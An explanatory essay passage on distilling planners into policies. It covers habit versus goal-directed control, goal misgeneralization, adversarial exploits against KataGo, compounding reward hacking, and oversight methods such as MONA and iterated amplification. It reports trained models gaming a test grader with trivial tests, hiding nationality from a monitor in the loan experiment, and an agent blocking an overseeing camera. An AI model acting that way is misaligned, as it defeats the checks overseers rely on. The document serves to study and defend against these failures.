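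A policy's origin is a practical criterion because developers can document it before anyone uses the system, but it is only a rough guide to danger. For example, a lookup table for noughts and crosses derived from a perfect planner is harmless. Any sensible rule therefore also needs a measure of capability, which Cohen and colleagues propose to judge by the resources used in training.

Distillation makes those resources harder to count. Most of AlphaZero's chips generated games by search, so a rule that counted only the chips that trained the network would miss most of the computation behind the policy. The same problem would arise if one company ran a planner that used a lot of compute and another trained a policy on the planner's recorded choices, because the second company's training might use little.

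Osogami (2025), in *Position*, argues that regulators should limit the sequences of actions an agent takes without human involvement, however its developers built it. The same limit would then apply to a planner and to a policy that imitates it. Osogami describes a system in which a slow component plans and a fast component then learns to carry out similar tasks without planning. Once the fast component has learned the routine steps, the slow one can go on to harder problems, and training becomes harder to separate from use.

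In its simplest form, the rule would allow an agent to take T actions in a row only if people already knew that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carried a very low risk. Ten available actions can form ten billion sequences of length ten, so regulators would have to judge most of them without trying them. Osogami also assumes that developers can recognise and exclude harmful single actions, which is easier for a robot arm than for a program that writes messages to people.

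Length alone would be a poor measure of danger, since a thermostat can switch a heater thousands of times without endangering anyone. Osogami allows for this by accepting sequences that are close enough to ones with a good safety record. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as close, and the same difficulty arises when a policy is used in a situation unlike its training examples.

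## What happens when the goal or the situation changes?

A planner and a policy distilled from it can make the same choices for months, then disagree when something changes, such as a road closing or designers deciding that an outcome they used to reward is now worth nothing. The planner can account for the change at its next decision, as long as its model or objective reflects it. The policy has only what it learned in training. Psychologists found the same difference in laboratory animals and devised a test for it, which works almost as well for machines.

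### The revaluation test

In the standard experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive by letting the rats eat their fill beforehand or by injecting them with something that makes them ill after they eat it. Finally, they return the rats to the lever and count the presses. The lever delivers no food during this test, so the rats can't learn from new experience that pressing is no longer worthwhile. If they press less, they must be combining two things they already know, that the lever brings food and that the food is no longer worth having.

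The result depends on how long the rats have trained. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes rats that press much less after moderate training but carry on pressing after extensive training (four and 15 daily sessions, for example). Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. Damage to one brain area makes extensively trained rats sensitive to the change again, and damage to another makes moderately trained rats insensitive to it. The brain therefore seems to have two systems, either of which can take over from the other.

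Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained the two systems in terms of reinforcement learning. One is a tree search, which works out the value of an action from its consequences:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum is over the possible next states. The value of a final state is what its outcome is worth. Suppose a rat has to press the lever and then go to the food tray. If the food is worth 1, going to the tray is worth 1, and so is pressing the lever. If the food's value falls to 0, the same calculation immediately gives 0 for both actions.

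The other system stores, or caches, one number for each action and corrects it a little after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the animal got, including the value of its new situation, and what it expected. The constant η sets the size of the correction. A stored value of 1 for the lever doesn't record that the reward was food, so it stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever and gets less than it expected. Daw and colleagues point out that this holds even if the animal already knows the food has lost its value. Drummond and Niv explain that the system stored only the total, not its parts, so it can't subtract the part that changed. Similarly, a driver who remembered only "ring road, 12 minutes" couldn't correct the time if she heard that the last stretch was closed.

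Search becomes less reliable with each step it looks ahead, while a cached value is unreliable without a lot of experience. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain, so an animal can rely on both systems within a single task. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When they were tested on a full stomach, they still pressed the lever but pulled the chain much less. The lever was two steps from the food and the chain only one, so the lever was harder to evaluate by search.

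A policy trained on a search's visit shares stores only a preference among actions, so it holds even less information about outcomes than a cached value does. It may also be unable to learn from results that are worse than expected. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* describes how people's habitual responses change after repeated feedback, but a network with fixed weights can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

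### Repairing the scoring flaw

In the invented game with moves A, B and C, the search gave 70% of its visits to C because a flaw in the scoring rule awarded it extra points. Suppose a policy has learned these visit shares exactly, and the designers then fix the rule.

Suppose the average scores are 0.40 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.83 for C, which fit the gaps worked out earlier. Without the extra points, C is worth only 0.30. The table gives the visit shares for a new search of 100 simulations, calculated from Grill and colleagues' exact solution with c = 1. The last column repeats the calculation after the policy has trained on the new shares.

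| Move | Score after repair | Policy before retraining | New search | Search after one round of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The planner switches from C to B at its next decision. The policy doesn't use the scoring rule, so until it is retrained, it will keep playing C in 70% of cases if it samples its moves, or every time if it always plays the most probable one.

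Even then, C doesn't disappear at once. The new search still uses the old policy to choose which moves to try first, so C gets 14% of the visits. A policy that copies those shares and samples its moves will play C about once in seven turns. A longer search, with 10,000 simulations, would reduce C's share to about 1.5% in the first round. These figures assume that the search's scores are accurate from the start and that the network learns its targets perfectly, so a real correction would probably take longer.

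The policy's inflexibility has one advantage for safety. If someone changes a chess planner's objective to losing as quickly as possible, it will use its full search to find losing moves, whereas the policy will keep playing moves that win. Someone who can change an objective but can't retrain a network therefore can't redirect the policy's skill. The protection is modest, because someone could add search back to the policy.

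The disadvantage is that nobody can correct the policy by editing its objective. The operator of a planner can lower the score for an outcome and expect different choices from the next decision onwards, but changing the policy requires new training examples from the planner or another source of better answers. A company that bought only the policy may have neither. It could block move C directly, which is easy in a game with three moves, but in most real tasks someone would have to recognise the bad action in every situation where it might occur. This disadvantage probably outweighs the protection, because designers often learn that an objective is flawed only when they see a system exploit it.

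### A fixed network that adapts

A network with fixed weights can still respond to new rewards if it has been trained to. The evidence comes from the two-step task, which researchers use to distinguish model-based from model-free choices. In a version for children that Drummond and Niv describe, the player chooses between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. The aliens' generosity changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

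Unusual flights distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the player takes the red ship, lands on the blue ship's usual planet and finds treasure. A model-free learner strengthens the choice that came before the reward, so it takes the red ship again. A model-based learner switches to the blue ship, because the blue ship reaches that planet 70% of the time and the red ship only 30%.

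In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a similar task. The network carried its internal state from one step to the next and received its previous action and reward as inputs. Tested with its weights frozen after training, it made the choices expected of a model-based learner, switching its choice after a reward that followed an unusual transition. Since the weights could not change, the network must have adapted through its internal state.

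An earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), reported the same behaviour and found that performance fell to chance when the network couldn't see its rewards. It also noted that a model-free system could produce this pattern with a suitable representation of the situation, and that its own network probably did so. A rule such as "if the last treasure was on the green planet, take the blue ship" gives the right answer without calculating routes. The 2018 study also measured the influence of several earlier trials. The network's pattern resembled that of rats, in which the same analysis had ruled out one model-free explanation. This makes simple habit less likely, but it's impossible to tell from choices alone which calculation the network performed.

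An imitating policy can learn some of this flexibility. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) trained one policy on the behaviour of another in a two-step task, and both showed statistically significant signs of model-based and model-free choice. The imitator learned from complete sequences of trials, because adapting to a reward requires remembering what happened before. Board-game training usually stores separate positions from games whose rules never change, so it doesn't teach a policy to adapt in this way.

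The two-step task is also easier than the revaluation test in one respect, since the networks discovered the new rewards by collecting them, while the rats had to adjust without doing so. The networks had also practised with changing rewards throughout training. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they would cope if something that had never mattered before became valuable. Researchers generally assume that the two tests measure the same ability in people, but nobody had checked this directly when Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) set out to compare them in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*.

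### When the goal is an input

Designers can make a policy more flexible by giving it the goal as an input. He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, did this for a robot hand that turns a cube to a requested orientation. Their planner uses a network that learned from people playing with the cube by remote control, without any particular goal. This network proposes 1,024 short sequences of movements, and a learned world model predicts what each would do to the cube. The planner scores each sequence by the best moment in its predicted future:

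scoreᵢ = maxₖ r(oᵢ,ₖ, g)

Here oᵢ,ₖ is the predicted state k steps into sequence i, g is the goal, and r measures how well the state satisfies g. The planner carries out the first part of the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again. Because only r depends on the goal, an operator can change the goal without retraining either network.

To distill this planner, He and colleagues took 54,000 recorded states, paired each with 24 goals and stored the planner's choices, all inside the world model, which produced about 1.3 million examples. Since each state appears with many goals, the policy can learn how the right movement depends on the goal. The table compares the policy's success in 128 simulated trials with the planner's. The last column shows a policy trained on the robot's own play, with each sequence labelled afterwards by the orientation it happened to reach.

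| Largest error allowed | Planner | Distilled policy | Policy trained on relabelled play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 radians (23°) | 72.7% | 40.6% | 25.8% |
| 0.6 radians (34°) | 91.4% | 72.7% | 53.9% |
| 0.8 radians (46°) | 96.1% | 86.7% | 71.9% |

The distilled policy takes 21.8 milliseconds per decision, while the planner needs about 134. The policy keeps most of the planner's success when the target is loose, but much less when it is tight. He et al. describe the distillation as a preliminary study, so the exact percentages may not hold up, but the results show that a policy can respond to a new goal without retraining.

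The goals in this study are all orientations of a cube. If the operator later learned that the cube gets scratched when it rests on one face, they could add a penalty to the planner's score for predicted states in which that face is down. The policy's goal input can't express that penalty, because the policy can adapt only to the kinds of goals its designers varied during training. Within that range, it also lacks the protection of a policy with one fixed behavior, because it will pursue whatever goal someone gives it.

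### Skilful behaviour with the wrong goal

When the situation changes instead of the goal, a policy may fail by skilfully pursuing something its designers didn't intend, as the simulated lunar lander did. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained model-free agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

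Shah and colleagues, also in 2022, found such failures in other systems. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that used the wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe the penalties it collected. Both this agent and the network in the two-step task relied on what had been informative in training, which was the partner's behaviour for the agent and the observed rewards for the network.

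A distilled policy could fail in the same way even if its planner had the right objective. In the original CoinRun levels, a planner would run to the right whether its objective was to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. As in noughts and crosses, its choices alone wouldn't show which objective it had. If the coin were moved, a planner with the coin as its objective would head for it, but a policy distilled from that planner might run past it, pursuing a goal the planner never had.

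Designers can prevent this failure by moving the coin around during training, but they first have to notice that its position matters. That is harder when a task has thousands of features that always occur together.

### The weakness in superhuman Go programs

Unfamiliar situations can also expose weaknesses in a policy that plays extremely well on average. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program trained in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could run copies of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the weights and could only make ordinary moves.

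The first opponent was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's policy without search. It won by getting the policy to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer rules. Once a simple rule prevented the policy from passing too early, the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained a second opponent against the version with this rule. It encourages KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This opponent won all 1,048 games against the policy without search. Against the original KataGo with search, it still won most of the time:

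| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on expensive home computers. Yet the opponent loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the opponent's games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

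KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the opponent won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the new network with 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000. It still captured rings of stones, though in a slightly different way.

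In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three later defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat all of them. Attacks require increasing resources, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues think much more training of this kind could plausibly make them impractical.

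These results are evidence against the idea that a network's steady improvement in familiar situations predicts how it will behave in unfamiliar ones. They also make it harder to claim that the planner would be safer. Giving KataGo about 2,400 times as many search visits lowered its opponent's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%.

### How errors pass between policy and planner

Search helped so little because it relies on KataGo's own network to evaluate moves and positions. In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture, often only one move before. Such scores do little to direct the search toward the danger. The search can correct them if it reaches the capture, but that may require a long sequence of moves to which the policy assigns low probability.

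Search worked much better in Leela's forgotten puzzles, because the winning lines were short and the network evaluated the resulting positions well. Extra search works well when the network misses a good move but accurately evaluates the positions a few moves later, and badly when it gets those positions wrong too.

Training then passes errors back to the policy. If the search overlooks the danger to a ring of stones, the next policy learns from its visit shares to overlook it too, and that policy guides the next search. A lost game could correct the value head, but in self-play both players use the same network, so neither is likely to exploit the mistake. Wang, Gleave and colleagues expect self-play to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, but this one remained because it rarely led to a loss in ordinary training games.

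The same dependence limits how well an operator can correct a planner by editing its objective. In the A, B and C game, the extra points are three steps away, so a search can reach them and apply the repaired rule. If they were 50 steps away, most simulations would stop earlier and rely on a value head that had learned from the old rule. The planner would keep choosing C until someone retrained the value head or the points came within reach of the search. In the second case, it might turn away at the last moment, like the rats that pressed the lever but left the chain alone.

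## Does the policy take over strategies nobody intended?

Training a policy to imitate a planner passes on the planner's discoveries in the same way as its mistakes. For the policy to adopt an unintended strategy, some process first has to find the strategy, which is often the harder step, and training then has to make the policy repeat it.

### What search added to move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol shows how far a search can depart from the network that guides it. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Envisioning's short online article *Move 37* reports that AlphaGo's policy network put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. About 325 points were still empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked that point about 30 times as often.

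A program that sampled its moves from this network would almost never have played move 37. The blog essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that AlphaGo played it because the move's score in the search outweighed its low probability. That score came partly from the value network and partly from fast simulated games played to the end, so the search needed a value network that could recognise the resulting positions as good.

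The selection formula for AlphaGo Zero gives a rough idea of how much search such a move needs. Suppose the network gives the leading move a probability of 0.5, and that move has nearly all the visits and an average score of 0.02. If untried moves count as 0 and the exploration constant c is 1, a move with a probability of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 50,000 simulations. After that, it gets more visits only if it scores well, because its exploration bonus stays tiny.

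Without the random noise that AlphaGo Zero adds at the root, a self-play search of 1,600 simulations would end before it tried the unlikely move. If the noise fell evenly on 325 moves, it would add nearly 0.0008 to each move's prior probability, and the search would try the unlikely move after about 1,300 simulations. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why exploration during training matters. If the search tries a strategy once and it scores well, that strategy can enter the training data.

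The exact board position before move 37 will probably never come up again, so a policy would gain little from memorising the move. To find similar moves in other positions, it would have to learn the idea behind this one.

Move 37 was also unforeseen rather than unintended, because AlphaGo's designers wanted the program to win. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When the reward may be wrong, people can't always tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or scores well only because it leads to situations the designers never considered.

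### What AlphaZero's network stores

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero's chess network. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can learn and use, and assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.

To find these directions, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search had rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

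v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ holds the network's activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ holds those for a rejected line. Such a vector represents something that the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced ones.

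Their next test, which bears directly on distillation, used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the later network in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained this student to match the later network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the others. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student agreed with the later network as often as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of self-play training did. Training on examples of the concept also helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

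The student learned only from move probabilities and never saw a search tree, but what it learned carried over to new positions. Not every idea transfers this easily, since this stage of the study eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Schut and colleagues tested whether the remaining concepts were new to people by comparing the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games described it better than those from grandmasters' games, which removed another 27.1%. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards.

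In one puzzle, White makes a bishop move that provokes Black into pushing a pawn, then moves the bishop back to a more natural square. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a lasting advantage.

The grandmasters' scores are weaker evidence than the student network's. The study had no comparison group for the grandmasters, and it counted their solutions as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, and they call the result a proof of concept.

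As with probes, finding a concept in the activations doesn't prove that the policy uses it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested whether it does by strengthening concept vectors inside the network. Without search, the policy then solved more puzzles on the matching themes. People had already named these themes, so the test doesn't show that the policy uses the new concepts.

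*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. A network trained on search results can evidently store general ideas as well as individual moves. It could store an exploit in the same way, because the training targets don't distinguish exploits from other strategies.

### How selection compounds

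Repeated selection can quickly make a rare strategy common. In the simplest case, best-of-n sampling, a policy produces n answers and a scoring program, usually called a reward model, picks the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as a search for a high-reward output. Developers can then train the policy on the selected answers, a simple method related to expert iteration.

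Suppose that a policy produces an exploit with probability p = 0.02, and that the reward model always ranks it first. With 16 samples, the winner is an exploit unless all 16 samples are something else:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

If the next policy reproduces the winning answers in the same proportions, it produces the exploit 28% of the time. After a second round the share is

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.99

because each of the 16 new samples comes from a policy that already reflects 16 older ones. In general, the share after r rounds is 1 − (1 − p)^(nʳ).

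This calculation assumes that the samples are independent, the reward model makes the same mistake in every round, the policy copies the winners perfectly and nobody removes the exploit from the training data. Imperfect copying slows the exploit's spread but doesn't stop it. If the policy moves halfway towards the winners' proportions each round, the exploit's share is 15% after one round, 54% after two and 77% after three.

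The exploit also has to appear at least once. In one round, best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so it can't create an answer that the policy never gives. With 10,000 questions and 16 samples for each, an exploit with a probability of one in a million per sample has only about a 15% chance of appearing at all. Tree search depends less on chance.

Selection can remove an exploit as well as spread it. If the developers repair the reward model after the first round, so that it always ranks the exploit last, an exploit wins only when all 16 samples are exploits. When exploits make up 28% of the policy's answers, the chance of that is about one in a billion. But if the developers wait until the share is 99%, the policy gives so few other answers that the same repair lowers the share to only 91% in the next round, then to 23%, and almost to zero in the round after that.

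### Overoptimization in practice

Increasing n raises the measured score, but beyond some point it can make the answers worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Reward hacking means scoring well through an unintended strategy. In the example, suppose ordinary answers have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The exploit has true quality 0, but the reward model gives it a 1.

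| Samples | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average measured score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 73% | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 256 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

True quality is highest at about seven samples. Someone who saw only the measured score would have no reason to stop there.

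Experiments with language models produce a similar curve. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the labels used to judge answers were noise, about the rate at which people disagree in real data. Performance declined beyond 16 samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls this rise and fall a common trend. It proposes making the selection more pessimistic, without retraining the reward model.

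Reward hacking comes from bad ranking, not from selection itself. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that, under fairly mild conditions, a well-chosen n is also optimal for the win rate, which is how often the selected output beats a comparison output. Even with that n, best-of-n remains open to reward hacking, because a method can win most comparisons and still fail badly in a minority of cases. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that provably eliminates reward hacking in their setting.

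These results concern selection at the time of use, when an operator can reduce n as soon as the answers get worse. Distillation removes that option, and in the example, a policy trained on best-of-16 answers gives the exploit 28% of the time even without selection.

Some evidence on repeated training comes from a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then train the policy to score well on it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people's true preferences. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the trained reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

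This is consistent with the compounding calculation, which assumes that the reward model never improves. It suggests that the calculation is a worst case for developers who keep correcting theirs. However, they can correct only the errors they find, and outside a simulation they have no gold standard to compare the reward model with.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

One way to keep a policy from taking over an exploit is to limit how far training can move it from a base policy that people already trust. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

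D = Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

where π is the new policy and π₀ the base policy. In the example, raising the exploit's share from 2% to 28% costs about 0.5 nats, provided the relative proportions of the other answers stay the same. A limit of 0.1 nats would hold it to about 11%.

The same limit would equally restrict a useful answer that started at 2%. Raising an exploit from 2% to certainty takes 3.9 nats, while making a brilliant move as unlikely as move 37 certain takes 9.2. A limit of 4 nats would therefore allow a policy that always used the exploit but not one that always played the brilliant move.

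Farquhar and colleagues raise this objection in general terms. The divergence measures how different a policy is, not how dangerous its actions are or how hard they are to supervise. The right limit is also hard to choose if overseers can't detect the reward hacking they want to prevent.

Other methods adjust the same trade-off. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature setting to best-of-n, which gives finer control over how much reward is gained and how far the result departs from the base policy. Quantilization aims for fairly good results instead of the best possible ones. One version chooses at random from the top 10% of what the base policy would do, so no action can become more than ten times as likely. The probability of an exploit that always ranks first could still rise from 2% to 20%.

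Developers who train in several rounds can also start each round from the original base policy instead of the latest one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found this the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimization. The compounding calculation suggests why. With a fixed reward model, the exploit's share would be 28% after every round if training restarted from the base policy, but 99% after the second round if it continued from the latest one. Restarting would also stop useful strategies from accumulating.

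All these methods need a base policy that deserves trust, which rules out one that has already learned the exploit from a planner.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require anyone to recognise the exploit. They call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so it can reinforce the first step of a plan that nobody understands. MONA trains each action only on

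r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing the actual results. In the game with moves A, B and C, an overseer who didn't know about the scoring flaw would see no reason to approve C, so training would not reinforce it for the extra points three steps later.

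The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The paper repeated the comparison with ten random seeds.

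In the second environment, the same type of model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 under both training methods, but the ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the original application, while the MONA model's performance hardly changed. The MONA model's score was about the best possible without using nationality.

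The third was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent received 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. The agent could score with both boxes by pushing one in front of the camera, and the second point was worth up to 100 extra steps. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped, while agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even when the approval was very noisy, they could find a horizon that avoided the exploit.

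The evidence is limited. The two language tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that it had something to learn. The researchers also tried a fourth environment, an auction in which they expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the result was inconclusive because the agents never settled on colluding.

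MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. For longer exploits, MONA removes only the incentive that training would otherwise supply, so a policy could still carry one out for some other reason.

MONA limits a policy's skill because the overseer's own judgment is limited. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA, because its benefits surprised human experts. They don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. A policy trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. They prove that the policy is at least as good as an expert if the approval equals the value that the expert would obtain after each action, which is the one-step improvement of policy iteration.

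Using a tree search to supply the approval would undo the protection. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing the approval on decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The trained model soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. To prevent this, approval has to depend on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer rather than on how it turns out. A search scores moves by how simulated play turns out, so a policy that imitates the search doesn't get this protection.

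### Amplification and distillation

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, compares AlphaGo Zero's training with his own proposal, iterated amplification. Amplification is any slow process that makes the current system more capable, as tree search does for AlphaGo Zero's network. Distillation then trains a fast network to reproduce the result, and the cycle repeats. Christiano wanted to keep this loop, which had made AlphaGo Zero strong, but replace the search.

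In OpenAI's version of iterated amplification, people break a task into pieces that the existing AI system can solve. The combined solutions become training examples for the next system, which learns to do the whole task directly. People then break up larger tasks with the new system's help. OpenAI distinguishes this from expert iteration, which strengthens an existing training signal, such as the result of a game. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that start without one.

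The hope is that the system will stay aligned, meaning it keeps trying to do what people want, if amplification and distillation both preserve alignment. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* acknowledges that Monte Carlo tree search wouldn't preserve alignment if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. People breaking tasks into smaller steps might do better, since they could refuse steps they object to.

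AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that such a loop can increase skill, but it can't show that the loop preserves alignment. In Go, winning is both the goal and the measure of skill, so a loss of alignment would look like weaker play.

The main objection, raised by one commenter, is that distilling the amplified system through an arbitrary step of supervised learning isn't safe, even if the amplified system is. The commenter added that making this step safe may be the hardest part of the proposal. A policy that closely matches the system on average can still fail in rare cases, and small risks add up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 50 rounds would be about 61%.

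A reply in the discussion referred the commenter to techniques for improving a system's worst-case behaviour, such as formal verification, tools for examining the network's internals, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the system fail. Adversarial training can still miss an unusual failure, as it did with KataGo.

The commenter accepted that the techniques could help create aligned systems, but doubted that a system distilled under such strict conditions could compete with the most powerful alternatives. Christiano himself said his approach had a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces. In *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that it was doomed.

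## What happens when language models learn from searched or reasoned answers?

When Christiano compared AlphaGo Zero with his own proposal in 2017, loops of amplification and distillation were used mostly for board games. Developers now train language models in much the same way. A model writes many solutions to a problem, a program keeps the ones that pass its checks, and the model trains on those. Some versions use tree search, but many do not. Most of the evidence on whether unwanted behaviour passes from teacher to student comes from experiments without search.

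### Text in place of moves

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words it writes one at a time. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for building a search around such a policy. In most of these methods, the state is the problem plus the reasoning so far, and an action adds the next step of reasoning. The search tree consists of partial solutions and branches wherever the model has tried more than one continuation.

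The search also needs a way to score answers. It can score finished answers only, for example by running code on a set of tests, or it can use a reward model to score each step. One way to score a step without human help is to have the model finish the solution many times from that point and measure how often it reaches the known answer. If 12 of 16 attempts do, the step scores 0.75.

When the model then trains on what the search found, the process is broadly expert iteration, but the training examples differ. AlphaZero's network learns one number for each legal move, while a language model usually learns the whole text of a successful solution. That text follows one branch of the search tree from problem to answer and omits the branches that failed.

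Text also has far more options to search than chess. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token continuations. Searches therefore consider only a handful of continuations that the model itself proposes, so they are less likely to find a strategy the model would almost never write.

The biggest difference between chess and writing is that the rules of chess determine who has won, while most writing has no such rule. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a program can verify the result, as in mathematics and coding. In those areas, studies routinely report gains of 10–40% over a model that always writes its most probable next token. In open-ended writing, search usually adds little to a strong model. If the reward model's scores are only weakly related to correctness, more search can make the answers worse.

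### Mixed results for tree search

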